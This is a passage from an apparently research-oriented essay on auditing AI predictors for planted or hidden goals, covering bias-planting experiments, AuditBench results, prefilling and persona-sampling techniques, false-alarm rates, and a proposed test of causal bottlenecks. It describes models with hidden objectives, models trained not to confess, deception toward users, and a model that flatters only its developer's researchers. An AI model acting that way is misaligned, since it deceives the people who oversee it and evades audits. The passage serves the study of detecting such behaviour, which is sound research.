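The closest evidence that readable reasons help comes from medicine. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in language models that answer clinical questions, then had an auditing agent look for them. The researchers also measured how often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias when the model chose the biased answer. Models that did this more often were also easier to audit by questioning alone (correlation 0.79).

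This correlation may arise because auditors find biases by reading the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that, since a strong, consistent bias might both appear more often in the reasoning and be easier to spot in the answers. Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, so an audit that works on one model may fail on another.

### No direct test of a causal bottleneck

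None of these models had to compute its answers from named causes. No experiment from LawZero or anyone else has turned up that compares detection with and without an explicit causal structure. None of the three papers on LawZero's research page makes this comparison, though that list is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to test their assumptions about meaning and their measures of contextualisation and epistemic caution.

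A test on medical risk models comes somewhat closer to extracting an explicit model, because the auditor builds a stand-in for the predictor. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers made three flawed copies of each model, and a language model audited them through queries. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculator. The language model's stand-ins differed from the real models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for those built by an analyst. An error of 0.126 would change a flood risk of 0.254 to about 0.231 or 0.279.

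The stand-in matches the predictor closely for so little work, but a good average fit doesn't guarantee that the auditor has found the flaw. If a flaw affected only one patient in 200, a stand-in could miss it and still fit well. The stand-in also describes how the predictor responds to its inputs, which may differ from what causes patients to die or recover.

Researchers could run a direct test in the valley by training some predictors to make a shut gate look safe and others with no hidden goal, and building half of each group with a causal bottleneck. Auditors who didn't know which predictors had the goal would then try to identify them. If the true detection rates were 35% without a bottleneck and 58% with one, researchers would need about 70 independent audits of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

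The researchers should plant the goal by training on the final answer, without choosing which named claim the network distorts. They could then see whether the network lowers the storm probability, which the council might notice, or encodes the bias in the decimals. This would test the premise that a biased answer requires a false claim, which no existing auditing game tests.

Counting false alarms requires predictors without a hidden goal. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the investigator knows this, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would flag a model without one. Suppose one predictor in 100 has a hidden goal, and an audit catches 58% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about one in ten flagged predictors would then have a hidden goal.

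### How far the results carry over

Planted goals are probably easier to find than goals that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations in ways that are easy to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets acquired during long and varied training would be more spread out. The results from the secret-word models support this, since mixing in unrelated conversations removed an unrealistic advantage. However, both groups trained their models not to confess. A model with an unintended goal might not have had that training, so a direct question might reveal the goal.

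Planted goals may also be the wrong kind of thing to study. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that if researchers inject an objective and the model then deceives people in pursuit of it, the injected objective is enough to explain the deception. The experiment gives no evidence that the model has an objective of its own, or of what one would look like inside the network. None of the designs tested in that paper could show that a deceptive objective had emerged from the model itself. Auditing games are still useful because a tool that can't find a planted goal is unlikely to find a subtler one, but a tool's success is less informative than its failure.

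One way to avoid the problem is to test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that help with planted behaviours may or may not help with natural ones. It scores a tool by how much the tool helps a second model predict the behaviour of the model being studied. Researchers could test a causal bottleneck the same way. If the extracted model helps someone predict how the flood forecast will change when the diary mentions melting snow, it is useful whether or not the predictor has a hidden goal.

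The most successful questioning techniques may not transfer to a system like the Scientist AI. Prefilling makes a language model continue a confession the auditor has begun, and user persona sampling makes it write in a role where it may reveal the hidden behaviour. A predictor that only gives probabilities for statements doesn't write replies or take on roles. The benefit of asking many varied questions should carry over better. One of AuditBench's models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when a helper had the model write messages from many users, some of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Similarly, a flood predictor that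 misleads only one council could pass every test that doesn't mention that council.
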